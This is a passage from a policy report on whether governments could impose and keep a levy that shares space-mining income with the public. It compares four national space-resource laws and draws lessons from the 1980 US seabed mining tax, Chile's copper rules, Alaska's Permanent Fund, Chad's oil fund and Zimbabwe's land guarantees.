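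These licences already produce some of the information a tax office would need. Luxembourg requires audited accounts and the names of shareholders who hold at least 10% of the company. Japan normally publishes where and how a company will mine, though it can withhold details that would unjustly harm the company. The UAE requires operators to report their results every year. A government that introduced a levy would still have to work out what an asteroid's metal is worth.

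In the UAE, a favoured company could perhaps also escape a levy without any change in the law. The chairman of the space agency's board may form a committee to exempt a particular operator from needing a permit or from any of the permit conditions, which could include the levy. Enforcement of the permit rules also seems to have been slow. The 2023 decree gave unlicensed operators six months to comply, yet in July 2026 the agency was still offering them a 90-day grace period, as reported in Aletihad's *UAE Space Agency announces 90-day grace period for space sector entities* (2026).

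### Does anyone have to share?

None of the four laws contains a sharing rule. Luxembourg charges between €5,000 and €500,000 for each application, but only to cover the cost of processing it. Under the example clause, a company with $40 billion in net value would owe $4 billion, several thousand times Luxembourg's highest fee. Mining companies may also owe ordinary company tax, but a government can spend that money as it likes.

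The UAE comes closest, though its operators might share knowledge rather than resources. Before authorising a mission, the space agency has to consider the exchange of scientific information with researchers abroad "to the greatest extent possible and practicable". Japan's act commits the government to work towards internationally harmonised rules, which may or may not include sharing.

The United States has gone further and rejected the idea behind most sharing proposals. In an April 2020 executive order, President Trump declared that the country "does not view [outer space] as a global commons". The order also directs the Secretary of State to object if anyone treats the 1979 Moon Agreement, which calls for an international mining regime, as binding on countries that never joined it. A later president could revoke the order, but the 2015 law would still let companies keep what they recover.

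| Country | Who can become an owner | Who authorises mining | Duty to share income | What it takes to change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | US citizens and companies | Federal government; agency not specified | None | Act of Congress |
| Luxembourg | Companies with their head office there | Ministers | None | Act of parliament |
| UAE | Nationals, local companies and foreign companies active there | Space agency | None | Decree-law, or a Cabinet resolution for the detailed rules |
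| Japan | Holders of a Japanese licence | Prime minister | None | Act of parliament |

The lack of a sharing duty fits these laws' purpose of attracting investors. Luxembourg's government presented its statute as a way to give private operators confidence in their rights in the press release *Luxembourg is the first European nation to offer a legal framework* (2017). Opinio Juris' *Redefining the Rules for a New Generation of National Laws and Agreements* (2025) likewise credits the Emirati and Japanese laws with providing legal certainty. The finding of no sharing duty covers only these four countries, so it does not rule out one in Brazil or Italy.

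### How easily could lawmakers add a levy?

All four countries have put mining rights in ordinary laws, so they could add a levy without amending their constitutions. The American law instructs the President to "discourage government barriers" to the industry. Companies would probably quote that instruction in protest, but it does not stop Congress from taxing them.

A supplementary article in Japan's space mining law requires the government to review the system, including by "fundamental reconsideration", in light of scientific progress and international talks, but sets no date. The mining rules can also change through amendments to the law on spacecraft control licences, because a Japanese mining licence is a special form of that licence. In March 2026 the government approved a bill to amend that law, according to Suetomi in *Japan Shifts to Next-Generation Space Transportation Regulation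 With Space Activities Act Amendment*. The bill mainly covers reusable rockets, servicing in orbit and return from space.

Luxembourg's government had to amend its draft space resources law after the Council of State, an advisory body, gave a negative opinion, according to The Space Review's *Luxembourg's law on space resources rests on a contentious relationship*. Parliament could still amend the enacted law.

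The UAE shows how quickly such rules can change. The president replaced the 2019 space law with a new decree in September 2023, and in November 2025 the Cabinet replaced resource regulations that were less than three years old. The Cabinet could therefore probably introduce a levy quickly, but it could also abolish one before the first payment.

The legal obstacles to a levy are therefore low at the moment, but political opposition will probably grow as companies invest on the assumption that they can keep everything.

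### The debate in late 2026

In December 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, asked which domestic and international bodies should oversee resource extraction on the Moon. In November 2015 Congress had asked for recommendations on domestic oversight within 180 days. GAO's *Moon Mining* (2026) poses one other question for policymakers, which is what lunar technologies to develop first, and neither question is about who should receive the income from extraction.

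Space resources may soon produce some income to share. GAO cites a reported estimate that the lunar economy could generate more than $300 billion in value by 2050. One company has reported almost $500 million in binding purchase agreements and government contracts for helium-3, a gas used in systems that cool quantum computers. But nobody has yet run a mining operation on the Moon. When NASA tested an industry-built drill there in March 2025, the spacecraft carrying it fell on its side in a crater, which cut the test short.

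In June 2025 the European Commission proposed an EU Space Act on the safety, resilience and sustainability of space activities, as Chambers' *Space Law 2025* (2025) reports. The Act would regulate operations in space but not the division of proceeds, so a European sharing rule would need a separate proposal or a considerable addition to this one.

Anyone who wants to tax space mining also has to choose between taxing net value and gross value. A levy on net value, like the one in the example clause, would raise little in the early years, when costs are likely to be high. A company that spent $600 million to obtain helium-3 and sold it for $500 million would owe nothing. A levy on gross value would bring in money from the first sale. Congress faced the same choice over deep-sea mining, another industry that did not yet exist.

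### The seabed law of 1980

Parts of the deep ocean floor are covered in nodules, mineral lumps containing manganese, nickel, cobalt and copper. Many lie beyond any country's jurisdiction. In 1970 the United States voted for a United Nations resolution that declared the seabed's minerals the "common heritage of mankind". Negotiators were supposed to define that phrase in a treaty on the law of the sea, but the talks dragged on and American mining companies wanted to know their legal position.

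The U.S. Congress responded with an interim law, the *Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act* (1980). The Act restates the common-heritage principle but leaves its definition to the future treaty. It also records the United States' legal opinion that anyone may mine the deep seabed, as anyone may sail the high seas, with reasonable regard for others. Congress therefore endorsed the principle without letting it delay mining.

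Under the act, a company first needs a licence to explore an area and then a permit for commercial recovery. A permit holder may "own, transport, use, and sell" the minerals, almost the same list of rights that Congress gave to space miners 35 years later. In 1980, unlike in 2015, Congress also attached a tax to the permits and named a purpose for the money.

The government also had considerable control over the companies. Only US citizens and companies could get permits, mining ships had to be registered in the United States, and companies normally had to process the nodules there. Coast Guard officers could board ships and seize minerals. These rules would have helped the Treasury check what a company had brought up. It would be much harder to check metal that a company mined on an asteroid and used in orbit.

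### What the tax would have raised

The tax was 3.75% of an "imputed value", which Congress set at 20% of the market value of the metals in the nodules. On metals worth $1 billion, it works out as follows:

- Imputed value: 20% × $1 billion = $200 million
- Tax: 3.75% × $200 million = $7.5 million
- Effective rate: $7.5 million ÷ $1 billion = 0.75%

The 20% was an estimate of how much of a company's total costs came from the mining itself, rather than from transport, processing and marketing. The Senate Finance Committee's *Title V of the Deep Seabed Mineral Resources Act* (1979) gives this explanation and projects that the tax would raise about $8 million a year once four groups of companies were mining at full scale. That implies sales of a little over $1 billion a year. The government's net gain would have been less than $5 million a year, because companies could deduct the tax from their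 taxable income.

Congress avoided one of the main problems with the example clause by ignoring a company's actual costs. The Treasury would have looked up the price of each metal in its most basic marketable form. The committee also expected officials to assume a standard mix of metals for each area of seabed, which would have left less to dispute. The table applies this method to the earlier example of a company that brings in metals worth $100 billion.

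| Cost the company reports | Example clause: 10% of net value | Seabed method: 0.75% of gross value |
|---|---:|---:|
| $60 billion | $4 billion | $0.75 billion |
| $90 billion | $1 billion | $0.75 billion |
| $110 billion | Nothing | $0.75 billion |

The seabed method gives the company no reason to inflate its costs. But at the 1980 rate of 3.75%, each of the country's 40 million people would receive under $19, compared with $100 under the example clause if it were assessed honestly. To raise the $4 billion needed to pay everyone $100, lawmakers would have to tax the imputed value at 20%.

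Lobbyists would be tempted to push for a lower imputed share. An asteroid company could argue that transport accounts for most of its costs and mining for only 5%. If lawmakers accepted this, the tax on $100 billion would fall from $750 million to under $190 million, even though the headline rate stayed the same. The method also requires a market price, so it would work for nickel but not for sunlight that a company collects for its own use.

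Companies could postpone the tax on metals they did not plan to process within a year. They would owe the tax, with interest, only if they later processed or sold the metals. A space version would need a stricter rule, because a company could otherwise stockpile metal in orbit for decades and borrow against it.

### How the tax ended while the licences continued

The money was to go into a Deep Seabed Revenue Sharing Trust Fund at the Treasury. If the United States joined a treaty that required payments into an international fund, Congress could use the money for those payments, but the act did not oblige it to. If no such treaty was in force for the United States after ten years, the money would be available "for such purposes as Congress may hereafter provide by law". In the meantime, the Treasury could invest spare money only in US government debt.

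Even this was firmer than the version the Senate Finance Committee approved in 1979, which let Congress spend the money on anything from the start and mentioned treaty payments only as one possibility.

The tax was due to end by 28 June 1990, whatever happened in the treaty talks, but the licensing system had no such end date.

| | US joins a treaty by June 1990 | No treaty by June 1990 |
|---|---|---|
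| Seabed tax | Ends when the treaty takes effect | Ends in June 1990 |
| Money in the fund | Can pay the country's treaty contributions | Congress may spend it on anything |
| Mining licences | Continue if they fit the treaty | Continue |

The right-hand column shows what happened. Negotiators adopted the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1982, but the United States never joined it. The tax had little chance of raising money anyway, because the act allowed no commercial recovery before January 1988, which left at most two and a half years of mining to tax. Even if all four groups had started at full scale on the first permitted day, the tax would have raised only about $20 million in total, based on the committee's estimate.

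Congress repealed the expired tax in August 1997, according to a note in the U.S. Code, but left the trust fund in place. The Treasury therefore still has a legal duty to transfer the proceeds of the repealed tax.

Meanwhile, the licensing power remained available. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the agency in charge, issued four exploration licences in 1984, and Lockheed Martin holds the two that are still active. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Interest in Seabed Mining in Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2026), NOAA has never issued a permit for commercial recovery. But interest has revived:

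- **24 April 2025:** President Trump signed an executive order that told NOAA to speed up licences and permits under the 1980 act.
- **21 January 2026:** NOAA issued a rule that lets companies apply for an exploration licence and a commercial permit together.
- **22 January 2026:** The American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, submitted the first such combined application.
- **18 November 2026:** By this date NOAA had reportedly received more than ten applications since the order. It had found seven of them, from five companies, to comply fully with the act's requirements, which does not guarantee approval.

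If one of these companies gets a permit and brings up metals worth $1 billion, it won't owe the $7.5 million that the law once required. To collect that money, Congress would have to pass the tax again, this time with companies already waiting to mine. The Congressional Research Service describes bills to write the 2025 order into law and others to stop deep-sea mining, but mentions none that would restore the tax.

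### How far the comparison goes

The seabed tax is weak evidence about whether governments keep their promises under temptation. It applied only to minerals recovered under a commercial permit, and NOAA never issued one, so no company had to pay the tax and politicians had no revenue from it to divert. Congress let the tax expire on the date set in the original law, so its end did not break a promise.

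The example clause also differs from the seabed fund in that it pays a country's own residents, who can vote. The fund was meant for other countries, through a treaty that the United States never joined, so no American lost a payment when the tax lapsed. A fund with domestic recipients might have had more defenders, but only if it had started paying them.

One argument for acting early is that, as MacAskill expects, rules on an industry that seems far away will meet little resistance. The history of the seabed tax supports this, since the Senate Finance Committee approved the tax by voice vote. But its low rate and short term may have helped, so the vote does not show that a permanent 10% levy would pass as easily.

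It is stronger evidence about timing. The committee expected no payments for at least five years, which made ten years look reasonable. More than 46 years after the act passed, commercial mining under it has not begun. If the ten years had started with the first commercial recovery, today's applicants would still owe the tax once they began mining. With AI, lawmakers could make the opposite mistake, and space mining could arrive much sooner than they expect. A term that starts with the first substantial payment, as suggested in the section on binding the future, protects against both errors.

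The act also made sharing depend on a treaty. Without one, miners could still get permits, but the public lost its claim to a share. Under MacAskill's clause on resources beyond the solar system, by contrast, nobody may claim those resources until countries agree. This gives a company that wants to mine a reason to press for an agreement, whereas a seabed miner could do well without one.

Lawmakers could apply this idea to the example clause by tying mining licences to the levy, so that the licences lapse if the levy does. Companies would then have a reason to defend the levy, or at least to keep it from expiring unnoticed. A later legislature could still repeal both the levy and the link, but it would have to vote openly, whereas the seabed tax ended without a vote.

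### A warning to investors

Congress wrote in the act that any future treaty should let existing miners continue without "significant new economic burdens" that would make their operations unviable. But a later section says this creates no "legal or moral obligation" for the government to compensate them if a treaty reduces the value of their investment.

This disclaimer covers only losses connected with a treaty. It would not apply if Congress imposed a new 10% levy without a treaty. An ordinary statute also cannot override a constitutional right to compensation, which is discussed in a later section.

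None of the four space laws contains a similar warning. They require compliance with international obligations, so a treaty could change what companies owe, but they do not specify who would bear the loss. A space law could go further than the seabed act and require every licence holder to accept in advance that a later legislature may introduce or raise a levy without compensation. Including this term would be much easier before companies have spent billions than afterwards.

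Investors would dislike the uncertainty. Congress found in 1980 that doubt about the future legal regime was likely to discourage investment in seabed mining. Still, four groups of companies took out exploration licences in 1984 under a law containing the disclaimer. They were risking much less than a full mining operation would cost, so this is only modest evidence that investors would accept such terms for an asteroid mine. A legislature could reduce the uncertainty by capping the future levy, for instance at 30%, so that companies knew the most they could be charged before they invested.

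## What happened to mineral rights and resource funds when power or prices changed?

Some rules about resource wealth have outlasted coups and price booms, while others collapsed within three years of the first income. A rule had a better chance of lasting if a group with power of its own, such as an army, depended on the income it provided. The American seabed tax never raised any money, but the rules in Chile, Alaska, Chad and Zimbabwe governed actual money or land, and each eventually faced a government with a strong reason to get rid of it.

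### Chile's dictatorship keeps the copper

On 16 July 1971 Chile amended its constitution to nationalise its large copper mines, which American companies had built up. Congress approved the amendment unanimously, according to law professor Vergara Blanco's *Breve historia de los textos relativos a la industria minera*. The amendment also declared that the state owned every mine in the country and could never give up that ownership. The socialist president, Salvador Allende, then deducted past "excess profits" from the compensation, which left the two largest companies with nothing for their main mines.

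In September 1973 General Augusto Pinochet overthrew Allende. The new military government sold hundreds of state companies and agreed to compensate the American copper companies, but it kept the mines. *Decreto Ley 1.167* (1976) confirmed the nationalisation, and the Ministerio de Minería's *Decreto Ley 1350* (1976) created Codelco, the state company that still runs the mines.

Pinochet's 1980 constitution kept the nationalisation from the constitution it replaced. One sentence in its transitional provisions keeps the nationalised mines under the constitutional rules that applied to them in October 1980. Cea Egaña, in *Sobre la tercera disposición transitoria de la Constitución*, argues that the sentence is permanent even though it is among the transitional provisions, and that changing it required the votes of two thirds of the serving members of each chamber. Congress lowered the threshold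 for constitutional amendments to four sevenths in 2022. Nobody recorded who wrote the sentence. Some members of the drafting commission had thought such a provision unnecessary, and Cea Egaña suspects that it came from a specialised military body or the government's advisers.

Piñera Echenique, Pinochet's mining minister in 1981, would have liked a private copper industry. He writes in *Una nota sobre la creación de la Ley Constitucional Minera* that he would never have supported creating a state company like Codelco. But Codelco owned the deposits that produced about 85% of Chile's copper, and he thought that selling it under an unelected government would start a "holy war", so he left the decision to a future elected Congress.

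Elected governments have not sold Codelco either. In July 2026 the leader of President José Antonio Kast's party proposed privatising it, but the government refused, according to El Mostrador's *Gobierno frena al Partido Republicano y descarta privatizar Codelco* (2026). The finance minister has since said that Codelco could take private capital in the long term while remaining state-owned. Lawmakers disagree about what that means, according to *Chile Debates Private Money for Codelco* (Mason, 2026).

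### A tenth of the exports for the armed forces

Chile's armed forces had their own reason to keep Codelco in state hands, because a 1958 law gave them a share of copper income. Pinochet's government strengthened the law. The final version, printed in Diario Oficial's *Ley Núm. 20.977* (2016), reserved 10% of Codelco's export income for the army, navy and air force. If this came to less than $180 million in a year, the treasury had to make up the difference. From 1987, that minimum rose with American prices. The money went into secret accounts outside the national books, and the text of the law was also secret until December 2016.

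This levy is the closest any of the four places has come to the example clause, except that the money went to the military. Both rates are 10%, but the military's share came out of gross export income. If Codelco exported copper worth $10 billion that cost $6 billion to produce, the armed forces received $1 billion, whereas a 10% levy on net value would have raised $400 million.

The levy applied only to Codelco, so selling the company would have put the military's income at risk. There is no proof that the generals kept Codelco for this reason, and national pride may have mattered just as much. But the armed forces also nominated one of Codelco's directors, according to Mining Journal's *Codelco military funding change gets closer*, so they were well placed to notice any threat to the money.

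The arrangement lasted for 29 years after the dictatorship ended. In years of high copper prices it paid the armed forces almost $1 billion, according to *Chile a step closer to scrapping copper sales funding for military*. Congress replaced it in 2019 with an eight-year minimum budget and a long-term fund, which LatinNews describes as subject to the comptroller general's supervision. Four years later, an article in the government's 2024 budget bill, quoted in LyD's *Minuta Presupuesto 2024 Ministerio de Defensa* (2023), proposed suspending transfers into the new defence funds for a year. The old law had required the treasury to top up the military's share in bad years, but transfers under the new law were already competing with other spending.

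Lawmakers could copy part of this design by paying soldiers' and judges' pensions out of a space fund. Both groups would then have a reason to defend the fund, and a government finds them hard to ignore. However, the public would be paying for that protection.

### Property rights for private miners

Chile's 1980 constitution kept the state's ownership of all mines, and Piñera Echenique writes that private investment stopped when companies read the text. They remembered the 1971 nationalization and wanted to know what they would receive if a later government took their mines.

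Some people in the debate wanted compensation to equal a mine's book value, roughly what the owner had spent on equipment and buildings. Others wanted it to cover all the metal still in the ground. Piñera Echenique rejected both and chose the present value of the mine's future net income, which is what a buyer would pay for it today. Suppose a mine earns $100 million a year, investors expect a 10% return, and the equipment has a book value of $300 million.

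- Present value if the mine runs indefinitely: $100 million ÷ 0.10 = $1 billion
- Present value if it runs for 50 years: about $991 million
- Gain to a government that seizes it and pays only book value: about $700 million

A government that pays a mine's present value gains nothing by seizing it unless it can run the mine better than the owner does. On these figures, a concession with no end date also costs the state little more in present value than a 50-year one.

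The Ministerio de Minería's *Ley Orgánica Constitucional sobre Concesiones Mineras* (1982) put this formula into law. It makes a mining concession the holder's constitutionally protected property for an indefinite term. Courts, rather than ministers, grant concessions and settle disputes over compensation. Changing the law originally required the votes of four sevenths of the serving members of Congress, but Congress has since lowered the threshold to a majority of them.

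When democracy returned in 1990, the law's opponents had a chance to repeal it. Piñera Echenique, who wrote the law, says that three successive governments did not try to change it at all, although several leading politicians had campaigned against it in the 1980s. He credits it with a nearly fivefold rise in copper production over 20 years. He is not a neutral source, but by 1990 a growing industry did have a great deal to lose from repeal.

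The nationalisation and the private concessions both survived, but the concessions gradually made the nationalisation less important. About 30 years after 1971, foreign companies produced 65.5% of Chile's copper, according to a critical history on Archivo Chile. Nobody had amended or broken the rule on nationalised mines, but it did not cover the new mines, and neither did the military's levy. A space-sharing rule that named particular companies or deposits could likewise come to cover a smaller share of the industry. The example clause avoids this by covering anyone under the state's jurisdiction.

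### The royalty of 2023

Chile's strong property rights did not stop it from raising taxes on mining. In May 2023, after more than four years of debate, Congress approved a new royalty, with a final lower-house vote of 101 to 24. The Ministerio de Hacienda's *Presidente Gabriel Boric junto a ministros de Hacienda y Minería promulgan ley* (2023) sets out the terms for companies that produce more than 50,000 tonnes of copper a year. They pay 1% of their copper sales, plus 8% to 26% of their mining profit, with higher rates for more profitable mines. A company that makes an operating loss does not pay the 1%.

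The ministry expected Chile's mining royalty to raise about $1.35 billion a year, or roughly $70 for each Chilean. A third, $450 million, goes to three funds for regions and municipalities, including one for towns near mines, smelters and mining ports, and the rest goes to the treasury. Mayors had campaigned for the royalty for years, and 302 municipalities receive money from one of the funds. Municipalities have staff, budgets and seats at political negotiations, so they are better organised than millions of people each receiving a small cheque would be.

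The companies also got a cap on their taxes. The law limits the total tax burden on a large mine to 45.5% or 46.5%, depending on its output, much like the cap suggested earlier for a future space levy.

In July 2026 copper was expensive, and the government expected private mining companies to pay a record $8 billion or more in tax that year, 32% more than in 2025, according to *Gobierno prevé que la gran minería privada pagará en 2026 el mayor* (Vera, 2026). Kast's government offered investors a guarantee that their taxes would not rise, rather than trying to take over the mines. *Megarreforma avanza a comisión mixta* (Quiroga Salas, 2026) quotes an opposition senator who called this guarantee a "padlock on democracy" because it would stop later governments from changing course. The opposition took the guarantee to the Constitutional Tribunal. After the tribunal ruled, the deputy mining minister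 said the government was working to introduce the guarantee as soon as possible, and Kast signed the reform in October.

This entrenches terms in the opposite direction from the example clause. If a country guarantees tax rates to its space companies before it passes a sharing rule, it may have to wait for the guarantees to expire or pay to end them.

### Alaska protects the fund but not the cheque

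In 1976, the year before Alaska began pumping oil from its Arctic coast, voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain mineral revenues into a Permanent Fund. The state may only invest the fund's principal. Spending it would take another amendment, which requires approval by two thirds of each legislative chamber and a public vote. But the fund's income goes to the state's general account "unless otherwise provided by law".

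In 1980 the legislature used this freedom to create a yearly dividend for residents. The first version would have paid more to people who had lived in Alaska longer, but the US Supreme Court struck it down in 1982. The state began paying every resident an equal amount that year, and an ordinary statute later set the amount by formula. Jay Hammond, the governor when the dividend was created, wanted it to give Alaskans a personal reason to protect the fund, and for a long time this worked very well. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of voters rejected a plan to spend part of the fund's earnings on government, and politicians dropped it.

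The price of oil fell from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to under $30 in early 2016. This left Alaska, which had no income tax or state sales tax, with a budget deficit of several billion dollars. Lawmakers could not agree on a plan, so Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the nearly $1.4 billion set aside for dividends (Bohrer, 2017, *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Walker's veto of PFD funds*). Each Alaskan received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. Walker called the veto by far the hardest decision he had made as governor and said it was necessary to protect future dividends (Associated Press, 2017).

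State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the words "unless otherwise provided by law" let the legislature send the income to residents without a yearly budget vote that a governor could veto. But Alaska's constitution generally bans reserving state revenue for a particular purpose, to keep each legislature free to set its own budget. In August 2017 the state's Supreme Court held that the 1976 amendment had exempted payments into the fund from this ban, but not the use of the fund's income. The legislature therefore has to approve the dividend like any other spending, and the governor can veto it (Justia, *Wielechowski v. Alaska*, 2017).

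The governor's veto makes Alaska's dividend easier to cut than to pay in full. Overriding a veto of spending takes three quarters of the state's 60 legislators, so a governor with the support of 16 of them can reduce the dividend below the amount set by statute.

| Year | Dividend per person |
|---|---:|
| 2015 | $2,072 |
| 2016 | $1,022 |
| 2019 | $1,606 |
| 2022, including a one-off energy payment | $3,284 |
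| 2025 | $1,000 |

The formula is still in the statute, but the state has not followed it since 2015. For 2025, the governor's budget put the full amount under the formula at about $3,900. Meanwhile, the fund grew from about $53 billion in 2016 to more than $80 billion in 2025. Since 2018 a law has let the state withdraw about 5% of the fund's average value each year, and most of that money now pays for schools, roads and other services.

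Angry recipients had some influence. Walker trailed badly in the polls before withdrawing from the 2018 election, and Mike Dunleavy won it after promising full dividends. But Dunleavy could not get the legislature to pay them every year, because full dividends meant deep cuts elsewhere or new taxes. Alaskans both receive the cheques and use the schools. Madison expected written rights to be weakest in this situation, when many voters want to spend the money on something else.

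After the court's ruling, Wielechowski urged the legislature to let voters put the old formula into the constitution, as Anchorage Daily News' *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Gov. Walker's 2016 veto* (2017) reports. He had no doubt that voters would approve it. Legislators did not give the amendment the two-thirds vote it needed, because it would have taken away their newly regained control of the money. A legislature that wants to protect a payment in the constitution should do so before the payment is large enough to solve a budget crisis.

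### Chad's fund for future generations

Chad needed a pipeline through Cameroon to export its oil, and the oil companies wanted the World Bank's support before they built one. The Bank asked for a law on how Chad would use its oil revenue. Chad's parliament passed Law 001 on 11 January 1999, more than four years before the first exports.

Chad's law put 10% of the proceeds into a Future Generations Fund, held abroad for when the oil ran out, and reserved most of the rest for health, education, rural development and other priorities. A committee of officials and civil society representatives had to approve the spending. Mail & Guardian's *Chad's oil creates more problems than it solves* (2006) reports that many people praised the scheme as a model when exports began in October 2003.

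Two years later the government was short of money and faced a rebellion in the east. The oil minister said that the law needed "adapting" to "the needs of the moment". He denied that the aim was only to get at the 20 billion CFA francs, about $36 million, in the fund for future generations, according to OGN's *Chad rejects law change objections*. In December 2005 parliament abolished the fund. It also added security to the list of priorities and doubled the share of revenue that the government could spend without the committee's approval, from 15% to 30% (Mail & Guardian). The president signed the changes in January 2006.

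The World Bank had more leverage than the outside supporters of a space law are ever likely to have. Its loan agreement with Chad let it suspend new credits, stop payments on existing projects and demand early repayment, according to Climate Diplomacy. The Bank suspended its programmes, and the account that received Chad's oil income was frozen. The International Monetary Fund says its own programme with Chad also stalled, partly because of the dispute.

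Chad threatened to stop exporting oil, and in April 2006 rebels reached the capital. The World Bank agreed to an interim deal within two weeks. In a memorandum that July, the government promised to spend 70% of its budget on reducing poverty and to create a stabilisation fund, which saves money when prices are high and releases it when they fall (World Bank, 2006). The Future Generations Fund was not restored. In 2008 Chad used its oil income to repay the Bank early, and the Bank withdrew from the project.

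The World Bank had the most bargaining power over Chad before the oil pipeline was built. Once the oil was flowing, Chad could do without new loans, and every rise in the oil price made the Bank's money less important. If a country adopts a space-sharing rule because foreign lenders or allies insist on it, that rule will probably weaken too as the country's income from space grows.

Few people inside Chad had a strong reason to defend the fund. Its beneficiaries were mostly children or not yet born, and $36 million was less than $4 per person for roughly ten million Chadians. Some foreign organisations did object, arguing in Oxfam America's *Chad's Oil Revenue Management Experiment in Crisis* (2005) that the oil companies led by ExxonMobil had a duty to defend the law, but the companies kept paying the government. The national trade union federation criticised both sides. ICFTU's *Chad* reports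 that the federation would have accepted a narrower revision that extended the law to new oilfields and added employment to the priorities.

That revision points to a real flaw in the law. Chad was very poor, and saving for the distant future was hard to justify while the government could not cover its expenses. A 2020 World Bank paper, *Designing Oil Revenue Management Mechanisms*, finds that a well-designed savings rule could protect Chad's budget from swings in the oil price. If a fund helps the current government in bad years, that government has a reason to keep it.

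### Ten years of protected land in Zimbabwe

Zimbabwe's case concerns farmland, but it is the clearest example of a constitutional property guarantee with an end date. At independence in April 1980, about 6,000 mostly white commercial farmers held around 40% of the land. Colonial governments had taken much of it from Africans. The constitution negotiated at Lancaster House in London allowed the new government to take land only if it promptly paid adequate compensation, which the owner could send abroad. For ten years, changing this guarantee required the votes of all 100 members of the lower house.

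The guarantee held for the full ten years, although Robert Mugabe's party had fought a war partly over land. The government bought farms from willing sellers and settled far fewer families than it had planned. From late 1987 Mugabe's party held almost every seat in the lower house but still left the guarantee in place. The unanimity rule was probably not the only restraint, because farm exports, foreign aid and the threat from a powerful, hostile apartheid South Africa next door also gave the government reasons to avoid a confrontation.

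The protection ran out in April 1990. In December parliament amended the constitution so that compensation only had to be "fair" and paid within a reasonable time, and it barred the courts from ruling that an amount was unfair. Mass seizures began only in February 2000, days after voters rejected a draft constitution that Mugabe supported. Many white farmers had backed the campaign against it, and a new opposition party threatened to win the coming election. Veterans of the independence war and other government supporters occupied hundreds of farms. In April parliament amended the constitution again, making Britain responsible for paying for the land itself.

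Later that year the Supreme Court ruled the programme unlawful. The government pressured the chief justice into retiring early, then appointed his successor and added judges. In December 2001 the new court upheld the seizures. An amendment in 2005 transferred the listed farms to the state and ended most court challenges. In 2020 the government agreed to pay $3.5 billion for buildings and other improvements, but has paid only a small part of it.

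The expiry of the guarantee therefore made seizure easier, but it happened when it did because Mugabe was in political danger. By then the owners were a few thousand people whom most voters had good reason to resent. They had money and lawyers, but few votes and no armed supporters. Farm output fell sharply and the economy collapsed within the decade, but economic damage restrains a ruler only if he suffers from it, and Mugabe stayed in power until 2017.

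A space company with a 20-year guarantee of its mining rights might be in the farmers' position once the guarantee expires, particularly if the public thinks it never had a fair claim to what it holds. A sharing rule could help the company, because people who receive a payment from a mine every year have less reason to welcome a government takeover of it.

### When governments seize oil companies

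*Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, by Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, is a statistical study of nationalisations around the world from 1960 to 2006. They found that governments were more likely to nationalise when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak.

Countries with weak institutions differ from others in many ways, so simply comparing countries could mislead. In VoxEU's *High oil prices and return resource nationalism*, an earlier summary of the research, Guriev and his co-authors also compared each country with itself at other times. A given country was more likely to expropriate when its institutions were weaker. They measured prices against their long-term trend, and the result held whether they measured institutions by the limits on the executive or by the level of democracy. Something else may still have contributed to the wave of nationalisations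 in the 1970s, when oil was expensive and many newly independent states were also asserting control over foreign companies.

In their model, nationalisation lowers the total value of the industry, but governments still do it when prices are high. In a hypothetical example, a foreign company earns $100 million a year from an oilfield and pays 40% of it in tax. A state company would earn only $70 million. Seizing the field would cost the government a one-time $400 million in lost loans and investment, and the government looks ten years ahead.

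| $ million | Normal price | High price | High price, tax rises to 60% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Company's yearly profit | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Government's yearly tax | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Yearly profit under state ownership | 70 | 140 | 140 |
| Extra income from seizure over ten years | 300 | 600 | 200 |
| Extra income minus the cost of seizure | −100 | +200 | −200 |

The high price doubles what the government can gain but doesn't change the penalty. A tax that rises with profit, like Chile's royalty, removes most of the temptation because the government already receives much of the windfall. The example clause doesn't do this, since its rate is fixed at 10% and the money goes to residents instead of the treasury. A government would probably leave the mines and the fund alone only if it received a rising share of the profits from a space boom.

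AI could raise the value of space resources much faster than any historical price shock raised the value of oil. In an extreme case, the oil price roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, but a space economy that doubled every year would soon be far outside the historical data. If the pattern still holds at that scale, the rule would be most at risk in the first years of the boom, while it still has few defenders.

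AI could also make seizure less wasteful. Governments that took over oilfields often lost the foreign engineers who knew how to run them. If automated mines work equally well under any owner, the state company in the example earns $100 million instead of $70 million. Seizure then brings in an extra $600 million over ten years even at the normal price, leaving the government $200 million better off.

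These findings concern governments that take assets from companies, but a sharing rule must also hold up when a government wants to take money from the public. High prices probably make both more tempting. A foreign oil company can sue abroad and warn other investors, while the recipients of a fund can only vote or sue in their own country's courts.

### Famous cases and forgotten ones

These four cases are too few to show how often resource rules survive, and they became famous for unusual reasons. Alaska, for example, pays cash to everyone, and Chad broke a promise to the World Bank. Papua New Guinea, Venezuela and Ecuador also set up funds for mineral or oil income, but later governments drained or closed them, which drew much less attention. Norway's oil fund is the best-known survivor, but Norway already had strong courts, a competent tax office and a long democratic tradition when it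 found oil, so its fund may have lasted for those reasons rather than because of its rules.

Comparisons within one country remove some of these differences. For example, Pinochet's government kept Codelco but sold hundreds of other state companies. But copper had constitutional protection, provided income for the military and was a source of national pride, so the effects of these three factors cannot be separated in this comparison.

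Alaska comes closer to a fair test of constitutional protection. The constitution protects the principal of the state's fund but not the dividend, and the same voters, governors and judges dealt with both in the same budget crisis. The state left the principal alone and halved the dividend. But politicians had no need to spend the principal while they could spend the fund's earnings. The fund's trustees have warned that the account holding those earnings could run short, and have proposed merging it with the principal under a constitutional limit on yearly withdrawals. If the account runs out before voters approve such a change, legislators will have to choose between cutting the budget and asking Alaskans to let them spend the principal.

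## Does property law protect the public's share or the company's claim?

Property law protects a company's claim much better than it protects a general duty to share. Once a company owns metal from an asteroid, a later government usually has to pay to take it. But that government can repeal a levy by ordinary law, and it owes the public nothing for the lost payments. Lawmakers could turn the public's share into property too, but this adds little protection unless somebody other than the government owns it.

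### A corrupt sale that Georgia could not undo

In 1795 Georgia's legislature sold about 35 million acres along the Yazoo River to four companies for little more than a penny an acre. The land covered most of what is now Alabama and Mississippi. Gillman, Graber and Whittington (2013), in *American Constitutionalism*, explain that the legislators had taken bribes and that voters removed them at the next election. The new legislature repealed the sale in 1796, but by then the companies had resold much of the land to investors who had no part in the bribery.

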